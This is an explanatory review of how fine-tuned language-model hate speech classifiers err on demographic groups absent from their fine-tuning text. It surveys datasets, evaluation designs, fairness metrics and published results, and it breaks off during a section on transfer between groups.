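# Classification errors on demographic groups missing from fine-tuning text

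## What is an unseen group, and what counts as an error on one?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Social media companies use classifiers to find hate speech in users' comments, usually with the labels "hateful" and "harmless". Developers make most of these classifiers by taking a language model already trained on general text and training it further on labelled examples. The examples seldom cover every demographic group that people write about. A collection of comments about women and Muslims may contain nothing about disabled people, yet the finished classifier will have to label comments about disabled people too. A group missing from the examples is an *unseen group*, and one that appears in them is a *seen group*.

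Most research on these errors concerns hate speech and toxicity. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review of the field, defines hate speech as speech that attacks a group or one of its members, or promotes hate towards them, because of an aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Toxicity is a wider category that includes comments that are merely rude.

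### How a language model becomes a classifier

The starting point is a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on a large body of general text before it is given a particular task. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, is the standard example. During pretraining, a program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network predicts them from the surrounding words. After each wrong prediction, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Over billions of words, the weights come to encode a good deal about which words go together and in what roles.

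Fine-tuning trains the same network further on labelled examples of one task. The developer adds a small output layer that turns the network's internal representation of a comment into a probability that the comment is hateful. For each example, the training program compares that probability with the correct label and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The developer then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the classifier flags every comment that scores above it.

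Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) used a typical method in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*. They trained classifiers from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on comments converted to lower case, with web addresses, hashtags and user names removed. They held back a tenth of the training comments and stopped training once performance on that tenth had not improved for five passes through the data. Because chance affects the result of each run, they trained each classifier five times and averaged the scores.

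Nothing in this procedure refers to demographic groups. The weights change only in response to comments in the fine-tuning text, so a group with no comments about it there has no direct influence on the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier still labels comments about that group, and nothing in those labels shows that the group was missing from the fine-tuning text.

Classifiers of this type are still the usual choice for detecting hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) describes BERT-type models as the standard backbone for the task, and *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, lists Amazon's as BERT-based. A newer approach is to fine-tune a large language model of the kind behind chatbots. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned one with 4 billion weights on about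 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, with many of the examples phrased as yes-or-no questions. The definition of an unseen group stays the same with these models, because the labelled examples still determine which groups are seen.

### What the two errors cost

A classifier that labels comments as hateful or harmless can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless comment that it flags, and a false negative is a hateful comment that it misses. *Beyond Hate* (2026) describes false positives in moderation as over-moderation and false negatives as under-detection. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of hateful comments that it misses.

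False positives penalise people who have broken no rule. In 2021 Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, analysed survey answers from 909 social media users and found that conservative, transgender and Black participants lost posts and accounts more often than others. Conservatives often lost posts containing misinformation or offensive material, which the sites prohibit. Transgender and Black participants more often lost posts about their own identities or about racism, which either followed the rules or fell into grey areas. The survey covered removals by human moderators as well as by software, so it shows how wrongful removals harm people but does not measure how many of them classifiers cause.

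False negatives leave abuse visible to its targets and everyone else. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 studies published up to 2021. Exposure to hate raised depressive symptoms by about 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect, but this estimate comes from two experiments. Two other experimental results showed lower trust between groups, and three correlational results linked exposure to slightly lower life satisfaction.

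The same group can suffer both harms. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) reports that platforms often fail to protect disabled users from abuse about their disabilities, and have also penalized some of these users for answering the trolls who abused them.

Fewer people now check a classifier's decisions before they take effect. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would transform its content enforcement. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Readers can learn little about any one group from company-wide error figures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If posts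 about a small group made up 0.05% of that content, Meta could wrongly remove all of them and the total could still be below 0.1%.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a classifier on 10,000 labelled comments, distributed as follows.

| Group the comment is about | Hateful | Harmless | Total | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,250 | 6,250 | 7,500 | 17% |
| Muslims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 | 80% |
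| Jewish people | 150 | 350 | 500 | 30% |
| Disabled people | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| All | 3,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 | 30% |

The overall split is realistic. Yoder and colleagues resampled their data to 30% hateful because they judged that ratio typical of hate speech datasets. Suppose also that a platform runs the classifier on comments its users have reported, where the four groups come up equally often and half of the comments about each group are hateful.

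The queue yields 1,000 comments about disabled people, 500 hateful and 500 harmless. If the classifier flags 60 of the harmless ones and misses 200 of the hateful ones, its false positive rate on the group is 12% and its false negative rate is 40%. Measures such as worst-group accuracy use counts like these.

Counting errors requires a correct label for each text, and that label depends on the task. Edman and colleagues define hate speech as abuse that targets a group, and toxic speech as vulgar or profane text that need not be hateful. If a wheelchair user swears about a broken lift, the comment is toxic by this definition but not hateful, so flagging it is correct for a toxicity classifier and a false positive for a hate speech classifier.

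### Four kinds of skew

The fine-tuning text in the example differs from the queue in four respects, and only one of them makes a group unseen. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, supply the vocabulary for separating them. They treat each input as a combination of core features, which determine the correct label, and attributes, which do not. In a hateful comment the core features might be a threat or an insult, and the group under attack is an attribute. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

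P(label | text) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(group | label, core) / P(group | core)] × P(label)

The first factor carries the genuine evidence, and Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same between training and use. Skew enters through the group and label factors. If we set aside the core features, we can calculate both from the table.

*Class imbalance* can be seen in the bottom row. Only 30% of the fine-tuning comments are hateful, compared with 50% in the queue, so the label factor favours "harmless" and probably leads to more false negatives for every group.

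Comments about Muslims pose a different problem because they make up 20% of the fine-tuning text but 53% of its hateful part. This gives a group factor of 53/20, or about 2.7, and multiplying it by the label factor of 0.30 gives 0.80. A comment about Muslims therefore starts with an 80% probability of being hateful before its content is considered, while the true figure in the queue is 50%. Yang and colleagues call this a *spurious correlation*, and it is also commonly called a shortcut. It can be expected to produce false positives on harmless comments about Muslims, even though Muslims are a seen group with 2,000 comments.

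Comments about Jewish people are rare in both classes, making up 5% of the hateful comments and 5% of the harmless ones, compared with 42% and 89% for women. Yang and colleagues call this *attribute imbalance* and expect the classifier to be less confident about the rarer group. Rarity alone does not have that effect in the arithmetic above, because the group factor for Jewish people is exactly 1, which favors neither label. A more obvious problem is that 150 hateful comments may leave out many of the ways people attack Jews, especially coded expressions. A developer can collect more comments or give the existing ones extra weight in training.

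For disabled people the group factor is 0/3,000 divided by 0/10,000, which has no value. The fine-tuning counts push the classifier neither one way nor the other. Whatever it does with comments about disabled people must come from its training on the other groups or from its pretraining. Yang and colleagues call this case *attribute generalization*. Written for a group g, the condition is:

P_train(g | label) = 0 for every label, and P_use(g) > 0

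Here P_train is the distribution of the fine-tuning text, and P_use is the distribution of the text the classifier is used on afterwards. An unseen group is absent from P_train but present in P_use. A group that never comes up in use causes no errors, and a group that has hateful comments but no harmless ones in the fine-tuning text is an extreme case of spurious correlation. Giving an unseen group extra weight doesn't help, because the fine-tuning text has no comments about it to weight. The balancing methods that Yang and colleagues tested also brought no gain on data with unseen attributes.

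Real datasets tend to be skewed in more than one way. CivilComments, which many toxicity studies use, is a collection of comments on news articles. The version Yang and colleagues tested has 148,304 training comments, and they class it as having both attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Its smallest combination of group and label still has 1,003 comments. Their three datasets with unseen attributes all consist of images, so their benchmark provides no direct evidence about unseen groups in text.

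One of those image datasets comes from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), which tests whether a model that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers recognises a Dalmatian. Earlier work had mostly varied how frequent each subpopulation was, but Santurkar and colleagues removed some from training entirely. They grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into broader ones, then split the original classes within each broad class at random between training and test. They also had people do the same sorting task, and their accuracy fell only slightly on the new subpopulations. This established that the task had stayed the same, so a model's errors could not be blamed on an impossible test.

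For hate speech, the corresponding assumption is that "hateful" means the same thing whichever group a comment is about. That may well be true, but the wording of hateful comments often differs between groups. Yoder and colleagues found that the words most typical of hate against a particular group often refer to stereotypes and histories specific to that group.

### Where a group begins and how to find a zero

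Whether a group is unseen depends on how finely people are divided into groups. Yoder and colleagues placed "trans men" within "LGBTQ+ people", and counted comments about Chinese women under both "Asian people" and "women". Fine-tuning text can contain a lot about LGBTQ+ people but nothing about trans men. In the invented example, there might be comments about Jewish people and about women, but none about Jewish women.

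It is also hard to verify that a group has zero examples in the fine-tuning text. The quick method is to search for identity terms, the words that name a group, but hateful comments do not always use them. Hartmann and colleagues cite a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence is plainly about race but names no racial group. Having people label who each comment targets catches more of these cases but costs more.

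Missing groups are common because many datasets are designed to cover a single target. AMI18, one of the 36 datasets that Edman and colleagues combined, contains tweets selected for a study of misogyny. For a classifier fine-tuned on it alone, nearly every group except women would be unseen. Broad datasets also have gaps. Yoder and colleagues pooled four broad datasets and kept the groups with at least 900 hateful comments. Disabled people were not among the ten groups that qualified.

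### Groups written about and groups writing

The table sorts comments by *target group*, the group that a comment is about or aimed at. The same 10,000 comments could instead be sorted by their authors' group. A group can be missing among the authors but present among the targets, or the reverse. For example, one dataset might hold 2,000 comments about disabled people, all written by people without a disability, while another might hold thousands of comments by disabled people about football and cooking. Yoder and colleagues add that the identities of the annotators who assign the labels also affect the outcome, but they study only targets.

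When no text is about a group, the classifier lacks examples of how people attack it and how they mention it harmlessly, so it can miss attacks or flag harmless mentions. When no text is by a group's members, the classifier lacks examples of how they write, whatever the topic. Hartmann and colleagues cite the misclassification of African-American English as an example of over-moderation that can silence the people who write in it. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) raises a similar concern about code-mixing, which means switching languages within a message. If developers tune a system on clean English, users who mix languages may face more false flags and longer reviews.

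A large dataset can consist mostly of texts by a few authors. Hartmann and colleagues report that a single author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and 90% of the racist ones in a dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. That dataset is one of the 36 used for Edman and colleagues' 2026 model.

Target groups are easier to study than author groups because readers can often tell whom a comment is about, but much less often who wrote it.

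### Absent from fine-tuning, present in pretraining

A group is "unseen" if the fine-tuning text never mentions it, even if the pretraining text does. BERT's pretraining text, which consisted of English Wikipedia and thousands of books, mentions disabled people many times. A classifier built on BERT therefore starts with some representation of words like "wheelchair" and "deaf", including whatever associations those words had in the pretraining text. But if disabled people are an unseen group, the fine-tuning text has no labelled examples of hateful or harmless comments that contain those words.

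Some cases are intermediate. Edman and colleagues describe HateBERT, whose developers continued BERT's word-prediction training on a million posts from banned Reddit communities. Abuse of disabled people in those posts would have shaped the network without being labeled hateful, and disabled people would still be an unseen group if the fine-tuning comments left them out. A group is rarely absent from the pretraining text altogether, but it could be if it took its name after developers had gathered that text, or if people discuss it almost entirely in a language the text doesn't include.

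## How is error on an unseen group measured?

Researchers measure a classifier's error on an unseen group by fine-tuning the classifier on text that leaves the group out, then testing it on correctly labelled comments about the group. To do this, they need to know which group each comment is about. Many hate speech datasets do not record this, so most of the research relies on the few that do.

### Datasets that label the group

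Three English datasets come up repeatedly. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released Civil Comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Researchers also call this dataset "Jigsaw" after the Google unit that published it. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) released HateXplain in the paper of that name, and Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) describe the third dataset in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*.

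| Dataset | Texts | Label for harm | Label for group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 1.8 million online comments, 450,000 of them with group labels | Toxicity, from "very toxic" to "not toxic" | Identities the comment mentions |
| HateXplain | 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab | Hateful, offensive or normal | Communities the post is about |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | A continuous score built from ten ratings | Groups the comment targets, in 8 broad and 42 narrow categories |

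The group labels in Civil Comments record who is mentioned, which is not always who is attacked. A comment that praises a Muslim doctor and insults a politician would count as a toxic comment with the label "Muslim". Toxic comments make up 8% of all comments, but 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention gay people.

In HateXplain, three annotators read each post, and a community counts as present if at least two of them chose it. They labeled communities in harmless posts as well as hateful ones, so a researcher can calculate a group's false positive rate from the harmless posts about that group. If a dataset labels targets only on hateful posts, a researcher can count the attacks on Muslims that a classifier misses, but not the harmless mentions of Muslims that it flags. It is also hard to remove all posts about Muslims from the fine-tuning text, because the harmless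 ones aren't labeled.

HateXplain has two weaknesses for measuring error on an unseen group. About 88% of its hateful posts come from Gab and 74% of its normal posts come from Twitter, so a classifier can do well by learning to tell the two sites apart. Annotators also had no option to mark disabled people as a target, yet a slur for people with intellectual disabilities is among the three words they most often highlighted in offensive posts. Fine-tuning on HateXplain therefore exposes a classifier to unlabeled abuse related to disability.

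The Measuring Hate Speech dataset covers both disability and age. Its annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insults or dehumanises someone. A statistical model combined the answers into one score and corrected for how strict each annotator was. The *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* treats scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech and those below −1 as supportive speech or replies to hate. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues deliberately collected extra comments from both ends of the scale, so the share of hateful comments is higher than on the three sites the comments came from (*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, 2020). Target labels can also be uncertain. To get a subset with clear targets, *Rating the Raters* (2026) used 5,990 comments that each had at least four raters, at least 75% of whom agreed on a single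 target identity.

### Training on some groups and testing on others

The simplest design is to fine-tune one classifier per group and test each on every group. Yoder and colleagues did this with ten groups. For each group, they built a corpus with equal numbers of hateful comments from four datasets, then used 60% for training and 40% for testing. The share of hateful comments was the same in every corpus. Because the datasets contributed equally to each corpus, differences in platform or annotation rules cannot easily explain why a classifier does worse on another group. F1 often fell from over 0.70 on the classifier's own group to under 0.40 on a different one.

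However, the corpus about women had 27,960 training comments, while the one about Christians had 1,816. The corpora also did not separate the groups completely. Comments that fell under two groups went into both corpora, and harmless comments with no target label could go into any corpus, whoever they mentioned. Where a dataset had too few hateful comments about a group, Yoder and colleagues used some of them twice. They describe this step before the split into training and test data. If they did it in that order, some test comments were copies of training comments, which would inflate a classifier's scores on its own group. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* describes an earlier hate speech classifier whose published F1 was too high because of a similar mistake.

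A classifier fine-tuned on a single group also covers fewer groups than most classifiers in use. The hold-out design is closer to practice. The researcher removes one or two groups, fine-tunes on all the others and tests on the removed ones. Chen, Risius and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, used this design to evaluate a method for new groups. On Civil Comments, they held out Muslims and white people in one test, and women and Black people in another. On Measuring Hate Speech, they removed whole categories, such as age and disability together. Training and test comments come from the same dataset, so the platform and the annotation rules stay the same.

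The measured error depends on which groups are held out of the fine-tuning text and which remain. A classifier may make fewer errors on comments about Muslims, as an unseen group, if the text contains many attacks on Jews and immigrants than if it contains only misogyny. Comments about several groups also complicate the measurement. Chen and colleagues require every test comment to involve at least one unseen group but allow it to involve seen groups as well. If Muslims are unseen and women are seen, a classifier may recognise an attack on a Muslim woman by the part that concerns women.

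In the third design, called cross-dataset testing, researchers fine-tune on one dataset and test on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* reports that in a 2019 study of four datasets, BERT classifiers lost between 2 and 30 points of macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 scores for each label. This is a reasonable estimate of how much performance a developer risks losing by using a classifier in a new setting, but it is weak evidence about missing groups because nearly everything else changes too. For example, experts labelled tweets as racist or sexist in one of the four datasets, while paid online workers separated hate speech from merely offensive language in another. A classifier can lose points between these two just because the annotators followed different definitions.

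### Sentences in which only the group changes

Researchers can avoid differences in topic and style by writing the test sentences themselves. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research to find out where classifiers go wrong. They used the findings to build 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability of a classifier. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate, such as threats and dehumanising comparisons, and eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" or a quotation of an insult by someone who condemns it.

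Most of the 3,728 sentences come from templates with a slot for the group. The template "I hate [IDENTITY]" yields one sentence for each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Since the rest of the sentence is identical, any difference in the classifier's output must come from the identity term.

Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on two Twitter datasets and tested both classifiers on the same 421 template sentences per group. The first labelled 35% of the sentences about women correctly and 69–74% of those about each other group. The second did worst on disabled people, at 37%, followed by women at 52%. The two classifiers had the same architecture, so the fine-tuning text is the likely cause of the difference. But neither dataset labels which group a tweet targets, so the result cannot show whether disabled people were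 unseen, rare, or common but poorly covered.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, had the same problem with ToxDect, a toxicity classifier fine-tuned on data derived from the second of those datasets. It detected 97% of hateful sentences about Muslims but only 23% of those about disabled people. They suspected that some groups were poorly represented in the training data, but its creators had published no figures on which groups it targeted. In the same test, the larger version of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier that Meta built from a large language model, detected 93% of hateful sentences about disabled people, and its lowest rate for any group was 79%, for immigrants.

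Jin and colleagues also measured the effect of the identity term alone. They took 333 templates with exactly one sentence for each of the seven groups and recorded the classifier's score for all 2,331 sentences. From each score they subtracted the median score of the seven sentences from the same template, then averaged the differences for each group. A positive average means the group's name itself tends to raise the hate score relative to the other groups' names. ToxDect's average for Black people was 34 percentage points.

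Templates leave out the ways people attack a particular group, because a sentence that works equally well for immigrants and disabled people cannot contain a stereotype about either. Borkan and colleagues found lower scores and more variation between groups on real comments than on template sentences. Jin and colleagues wanted more natural sentences, so they used GPT-HateCheck, a related test suite written by a language model, to get the detection rates above. Röttger and colleagues caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness.

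The number of harmless sentences is also small. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), which used HateCheck to test a newer kind of classifier, counts 373 hateful and 111 harmless sentences about disabled people. A classifier that flagged every sentence as hateful would be 77% accurate on this group. With 111 harmless sentences, a measured false positive rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points, even if we treat sentences from the same template as independent. Researchers can add groups by filling the templates with new identity terms. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides similar tests in ten languages.

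### What an F1 score hides

All these designs produce the same four counts for each group: true positives (TP, hateful comments flagged), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN, harmless comments left alone). The usual summary is the F1 score for the hateful class:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

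Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test comments are hateful, the share that Yoder and colleagues used. A classifier that flags every comment has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.30, so its F1 is 0.60/1.30, or about 0.46. Such a classifier would be useless, but its F1 is higher than many of the scores on unseen groups in their study.

An F1 of 0.40 can come from very different behaviour. Solving the formula for recall gives recall = 0.2 × precision / (precision − 0.2), and each of these classifiers satisfies it:

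| Precision | Recall | Hateful comments caught, of 300 | Harmless comments flagged, of 700 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 180 | 420 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 120 | 180 | 26% | 60% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 90 | 60 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 80 | 20 | 3% | 73% |

The classifier in the top row flags 60% of the comments in each class, as random flagging at that rate would. The one in the bottom row rarely flags a harmless comment but misses almost three quarters of the attacks. Their F1 scores don't show this difference.

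F1 also changes with the share of hateful comments, even when the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the invented example from the previous section, the false positive and false negative rates on disabled people were 12% and 40%. Half the comments were hateful, which gives an F1 of 0.70. If only 5% were hateful, the same error rates would give an F1 of 0.31. Comparing F1 between two groups is misleading unless both test sets have the same share of hateful comments.

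### Worst groups and average gaps

Other measures start from the error rates of each group. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy on any combination of group and correct label:

worst-group accuracy = min over g and y of P(predicted label = y | group = g, correct label = y)

Worst-group accuracy equals 1 minus the highest false positive or false negative rate of any group. If disabled people are the worst-served group in the invented example, it is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models whose data changes between training and use, applies this measure to Civil Comments with eight identities and two labels, or 16 combinations. All eight identities also appear in the training data, as *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out, so published worst-group accuracies on this benchmark are results for seen groups.

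The *equality differences* measure how unevenly a classifier treats the groups. Chen and colleagues divide an older measure by the number of groups, n, so that results from different datasets are comparable:

nFPED = (1/n) × Σ |FPR − FPR_g|

nFNED = (1/n) × Σ |FNR − FNR_g|

FPR and FNR are the error rates on the whole test set, and FPR_g and FNR_g are the rates on group g. Zero means every group has the same rate.

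A classifier can have similar error rates on different unseen groups and still perform badly on all of them. Suppose two unseen groups have false positive rates of 0.30 and 0.32, with the same number of harmless comments about each. The overall rate is 0.31, each group is 0.01 away from it, and the normalised difference is 0.01. The difference is small, but the classifier wrongly flags almost a third of the harmless comments about both groups. If its false positive rate on seen groups is 0.05, the rate on unseen groups is about six times as high, but a test set containing only comments about unseen groups cannot show this.

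In one test by Chen and colleagues on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, the method with the lowest equality differences of the six compared, 0.006 and 0.004, labelled only 50% of the comments correctly. They also combine the two differences into a harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller of the two. Since lower is better, a classifier can score well even if one difference is large. One method with differences of 0.001 for false positives and 0.084 for false negatives received a combined value of 0.003. It is safer to report the false positive and false negative rates for every unseen group, next to the same rates for seen groups.

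Error rates depend on the threshold, and a change of threshold can turn false positives into false negatives. Borkan and colleagues avoid this with measures based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. They calculate it for three sets of comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless comments about the same group.
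- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about the group with harmful comments about anything else. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC compares harmful comments about the group with harmless comments about anything else. A low value points to false negatives.

In 2019 they applied these metrics to an early version of Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, using template sentences. For the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. The classifier almost perfectly separated toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but it usually scored the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences without the word. A separate threshold for that word would have fixed most of the errors, but a single threshold for all comments could not. A later version, retrained with additional harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

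### Is the group missing, or just harder?

Most studies compare a classifier's score on seen groups with its score on an unseen one. A gap between the two does not prove that the missing examples caused it, since hate against the unseen group may be harder to recognise for any classifier. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate the two explanations by adding a second reference point. The *source drop* compares the model's score on the new data with its score on the kind of data it was trained on. The *target drop* compares the same score with that of a model trained on the new kind of data:

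source drop = (trained on seen, tested on seen) − (trained on seen, tested on unseen)

target drop = (trained on unseen, tested on unseen) − (trained on seen, tested on unseen)

They illustrate the difference with a model that scores 90 on its own data, A, and 75 on two new sets, B and C. The source drop is 15 points for both. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so training on the right data would have gained only 5 points. A model trained on C scores 70 on C, 5 points below the model trained on A, so the 15-point drop on C comes entirely from C being harder.

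Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, such as reviews of different products. They found that when a model scored much lower on a new domain than on the one it was trained on, the reason was often that the new domain was harder. Their seven tasks did not include hate speech, but the same calculation applies to demographic groups. The most important comparison is between two classifiers on the same test set about a group, when only one of them saw that group in fine-tuning.

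Suppose the classifier in the invented example misses 15% of hateful comments about women and 40% of those about disabled people. The developer then fine-tunes a second classifier, replacing 1,000 of the 10,000 comments with comments about disabled people and keeping the share of hateful ones at 30%. If the second classifier misses 30% of hateful comments about disabled people, the group's absence from the original fine-tuning text accounts for 10 of the 25 percentage points between the two groups' error rates. The other 15 points remain even after fine-tuning on comments about disabled people.

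The comments have to replace others because adding them would give the second classifier 11,000 examples. Calderon and colleagues found that larger fine-tuning sets improve scores on both familiar and new domains, so part of any gain could come from the extra data. The same problem affects the grid of results from Yoder and colleagues. Each group's test set was scored by its own classifier and by nine others, which gives the right pairs to compare, but the training sets differ in size by a factor of up to 15. The classifier fine-tuned on comments about Christians had far less data than the one fine-tuned on comments about women. When both are tested on comments about Christians, this difference makes the loss in performance from not seeing the group look smaller than it is. When both are tested on comments about women, it makes the loss look larger.

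### Choosing a model without looking at the answer

Developers usually fine-tune many versions of a classifier, with different learning rates or stopping points, and keep the best one. What counts as best depends on the comments used for the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, distinguish three rules, which look like this for demographic groups:

1. Set aside some comments about the seen groups and keep the version that does best on them.
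2. Leave out each seen group in turn, fine-tune on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average score on the groups left out.
3. Keep the version that does best on labelled comments about the unseen group, which is known as oracle selection.

Only the first two are possible when a group is truly unseen. A developer who had labelled comments about disabled people could add them to the fine-tuning text, and the group would no longer be unseen. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) likewise calls it unrealistic to assume access to the test setting. It cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who found that most of the gains from special training methods on a set of coloured digit images vanished once researchers stopped using test data to choose the model.

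*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, reports that most studies in its field still choose a model version by its results on seen groups. Yoder and colleagues also used seen groups to decide when to stop training. The version that does best on women and Muslims may not be the best on disabled people, but a developer would face the same problem, so the resulting error belongs in the measurement. The same reasoning applies to the threshold, because a value tuned on the unseen group would hide the kind of score shift that Borkan and colleagues found.

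Some studies also report oracle results, which show how well a method could do with a perfect choice of settings. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains for these results, since settings are less likely to suit all of them by chance than to suit just one. For hate speech, this means holding out several groups and choosing one version of the classifier for all of them.

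## How much worse do classifiers do on groups they were not fine-tuned on?

Classifiers have lost from about 5 to more than 30 points on groups missing from their fine-tuning text. The losses were small for large language models fine-tuned in 2025 on posts about many groups, and large in a 2022 experiment in which a much smaller model was fine-tuned on comments about one group at a time. The experiments differ in both model size and the number of groups covered, so they cannot show which matters more.

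### Large models and new targets

In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B on text from PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 English posts. Each post is labelled as a dehumanising comparison, a threat, a derogatory opinion, support for hate crimes, or not hateful. Annotators also marked the phrases behind each label, such as the target "artists" and the comparison "are parasites". One version of each model learned to output only the label. Another learned to mark the phrases, and fixed rules then derived the label from them.

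Calabrese and colleagues chose test groups that PLEAD does not cover: pregnant people, people with serious diseases, veterans, and eleven ethnic or national groups such as Taiwanese people, Ukrainians and Puerto Ricans. Language models wrote the test posts around phrases that refer to these groups. Two of the tests draw their insults, threats and comparisons from the same pool, but one has targets that occur in PLEAD and the other has new targets. The researchers report results for both tests but do not compare them directly. The scores below are for models fine-tuned only on PLEAD, and are roughly the percentage of posts labelled correctly.

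| Model | Output | Familiar targets | New targets | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Label only | 56.4 | 50.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Marked phrases | 60.4 | 55.4 | 5.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Label only | 56.0 | 50.7 | 5.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Marked phrases | 59.3 | 51.8 | 7.6 |

Each test has a little over 1,000 posts, so chance alone could move the difference between two scores by about 4 points. All four losses are larger than that, but they are not independent because the models labelled the same posts.

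The quality of the test posts is a bigger concern. An expert checked 100 posts from each test and found that 76% had the correct label. Wrong labels lower both scores and probably shrink the difference between them. Some of the new targets are not demographic groups; one post, for example, insults a house. A model also loses a point for labeling a threat as a derogatory opinion, even though a moderator would remove the post either way. The scores therefore do not measure how many more attacks on a new group a classifier would miss.

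Both models scored above 75 on PLEAD's own test posts. Most of the drop from there to the low 50s also occurred with familiar targets, so the new groups can't explain it. The probable causes are the machine-written text, the unusual pairings of targets and insults, and the wrong labels. Attributing the whole drop from 75 to 51 to the new groups would overstate their effect about fourfold. But the test may also understate the effect of unfamiliar groups, because the new groups are narrow. If PLEAD contains attacks on Asian people in general, learning from them would help a model classify posts about Taiwanese people.

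Edman and colleagues left out whole datasets instead of groups. For each of nine test datasets, they fine-tuned their 4-billion-weight model again without that dataset's training examples. The average score fell from 70.3 to 56.4, not far above the 50.4 the same model scored with no hate speech fine-tuning.

Much of that drop came from unfamiliar classification tasks. When the omitted dataset's task was to sort sexist posts into categories that no other dataset used, the score fell from 71.2 to 43.4. On the five tasks that only involve deciding whether a post is, for example, hateful or offensive, scores fell by about 3 to 8 points. The smallest drop was on the misogyny dataset AMI18, from 81.0 to 78.4. Women were not missing from that model's fine-tuning text, which included almost 14,000 examples from another dataset about sexism.

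### One classifier for each of ten groups

In the 2022 experiment, Yoder and colleagues trained each DistilBERT classifier on hate against only one of ten groups: women, Black people, Muslims and Arabs, LGBTQ+ people, Asian people, Latinx people, Jews, white people, men and Christians. The data came from four datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which collects posts from Reddit, Twitter, Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

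A classifier's F1 often fell from above 0.70 on the group it was fine-tuned on to below 0.40 on another. Yoder and colleagues also tested logistic regression, a much simpler method that scores a comment by the words in it. Its F1 was at least 0.1 lower, but how well it transferred between groups followed a similar pattern, so the pattern is not specific to DistilBERT.

The hate labels in these corpora are broad. A Civil Comments text counted as hateful if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, and a HateXplain post counted as hateful if at least one annotator labeled it that way. Some texts labeled hateful are therefore only rude, or are cases annotators disagreed on. This affects every group's corpus, but perhaps not equally, because annotators may disagree more about some groups than others.

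#### Race, religion and gender

Classifiers did better on a new group if it belonged to the same demographic category as the group they were trained on. When Yoder and colleagues reduced the grid of scores to two dimensions and plotted the groups, they formed three clusters: one for religion, one for race and ethnicity, and one for gender and sexuality.

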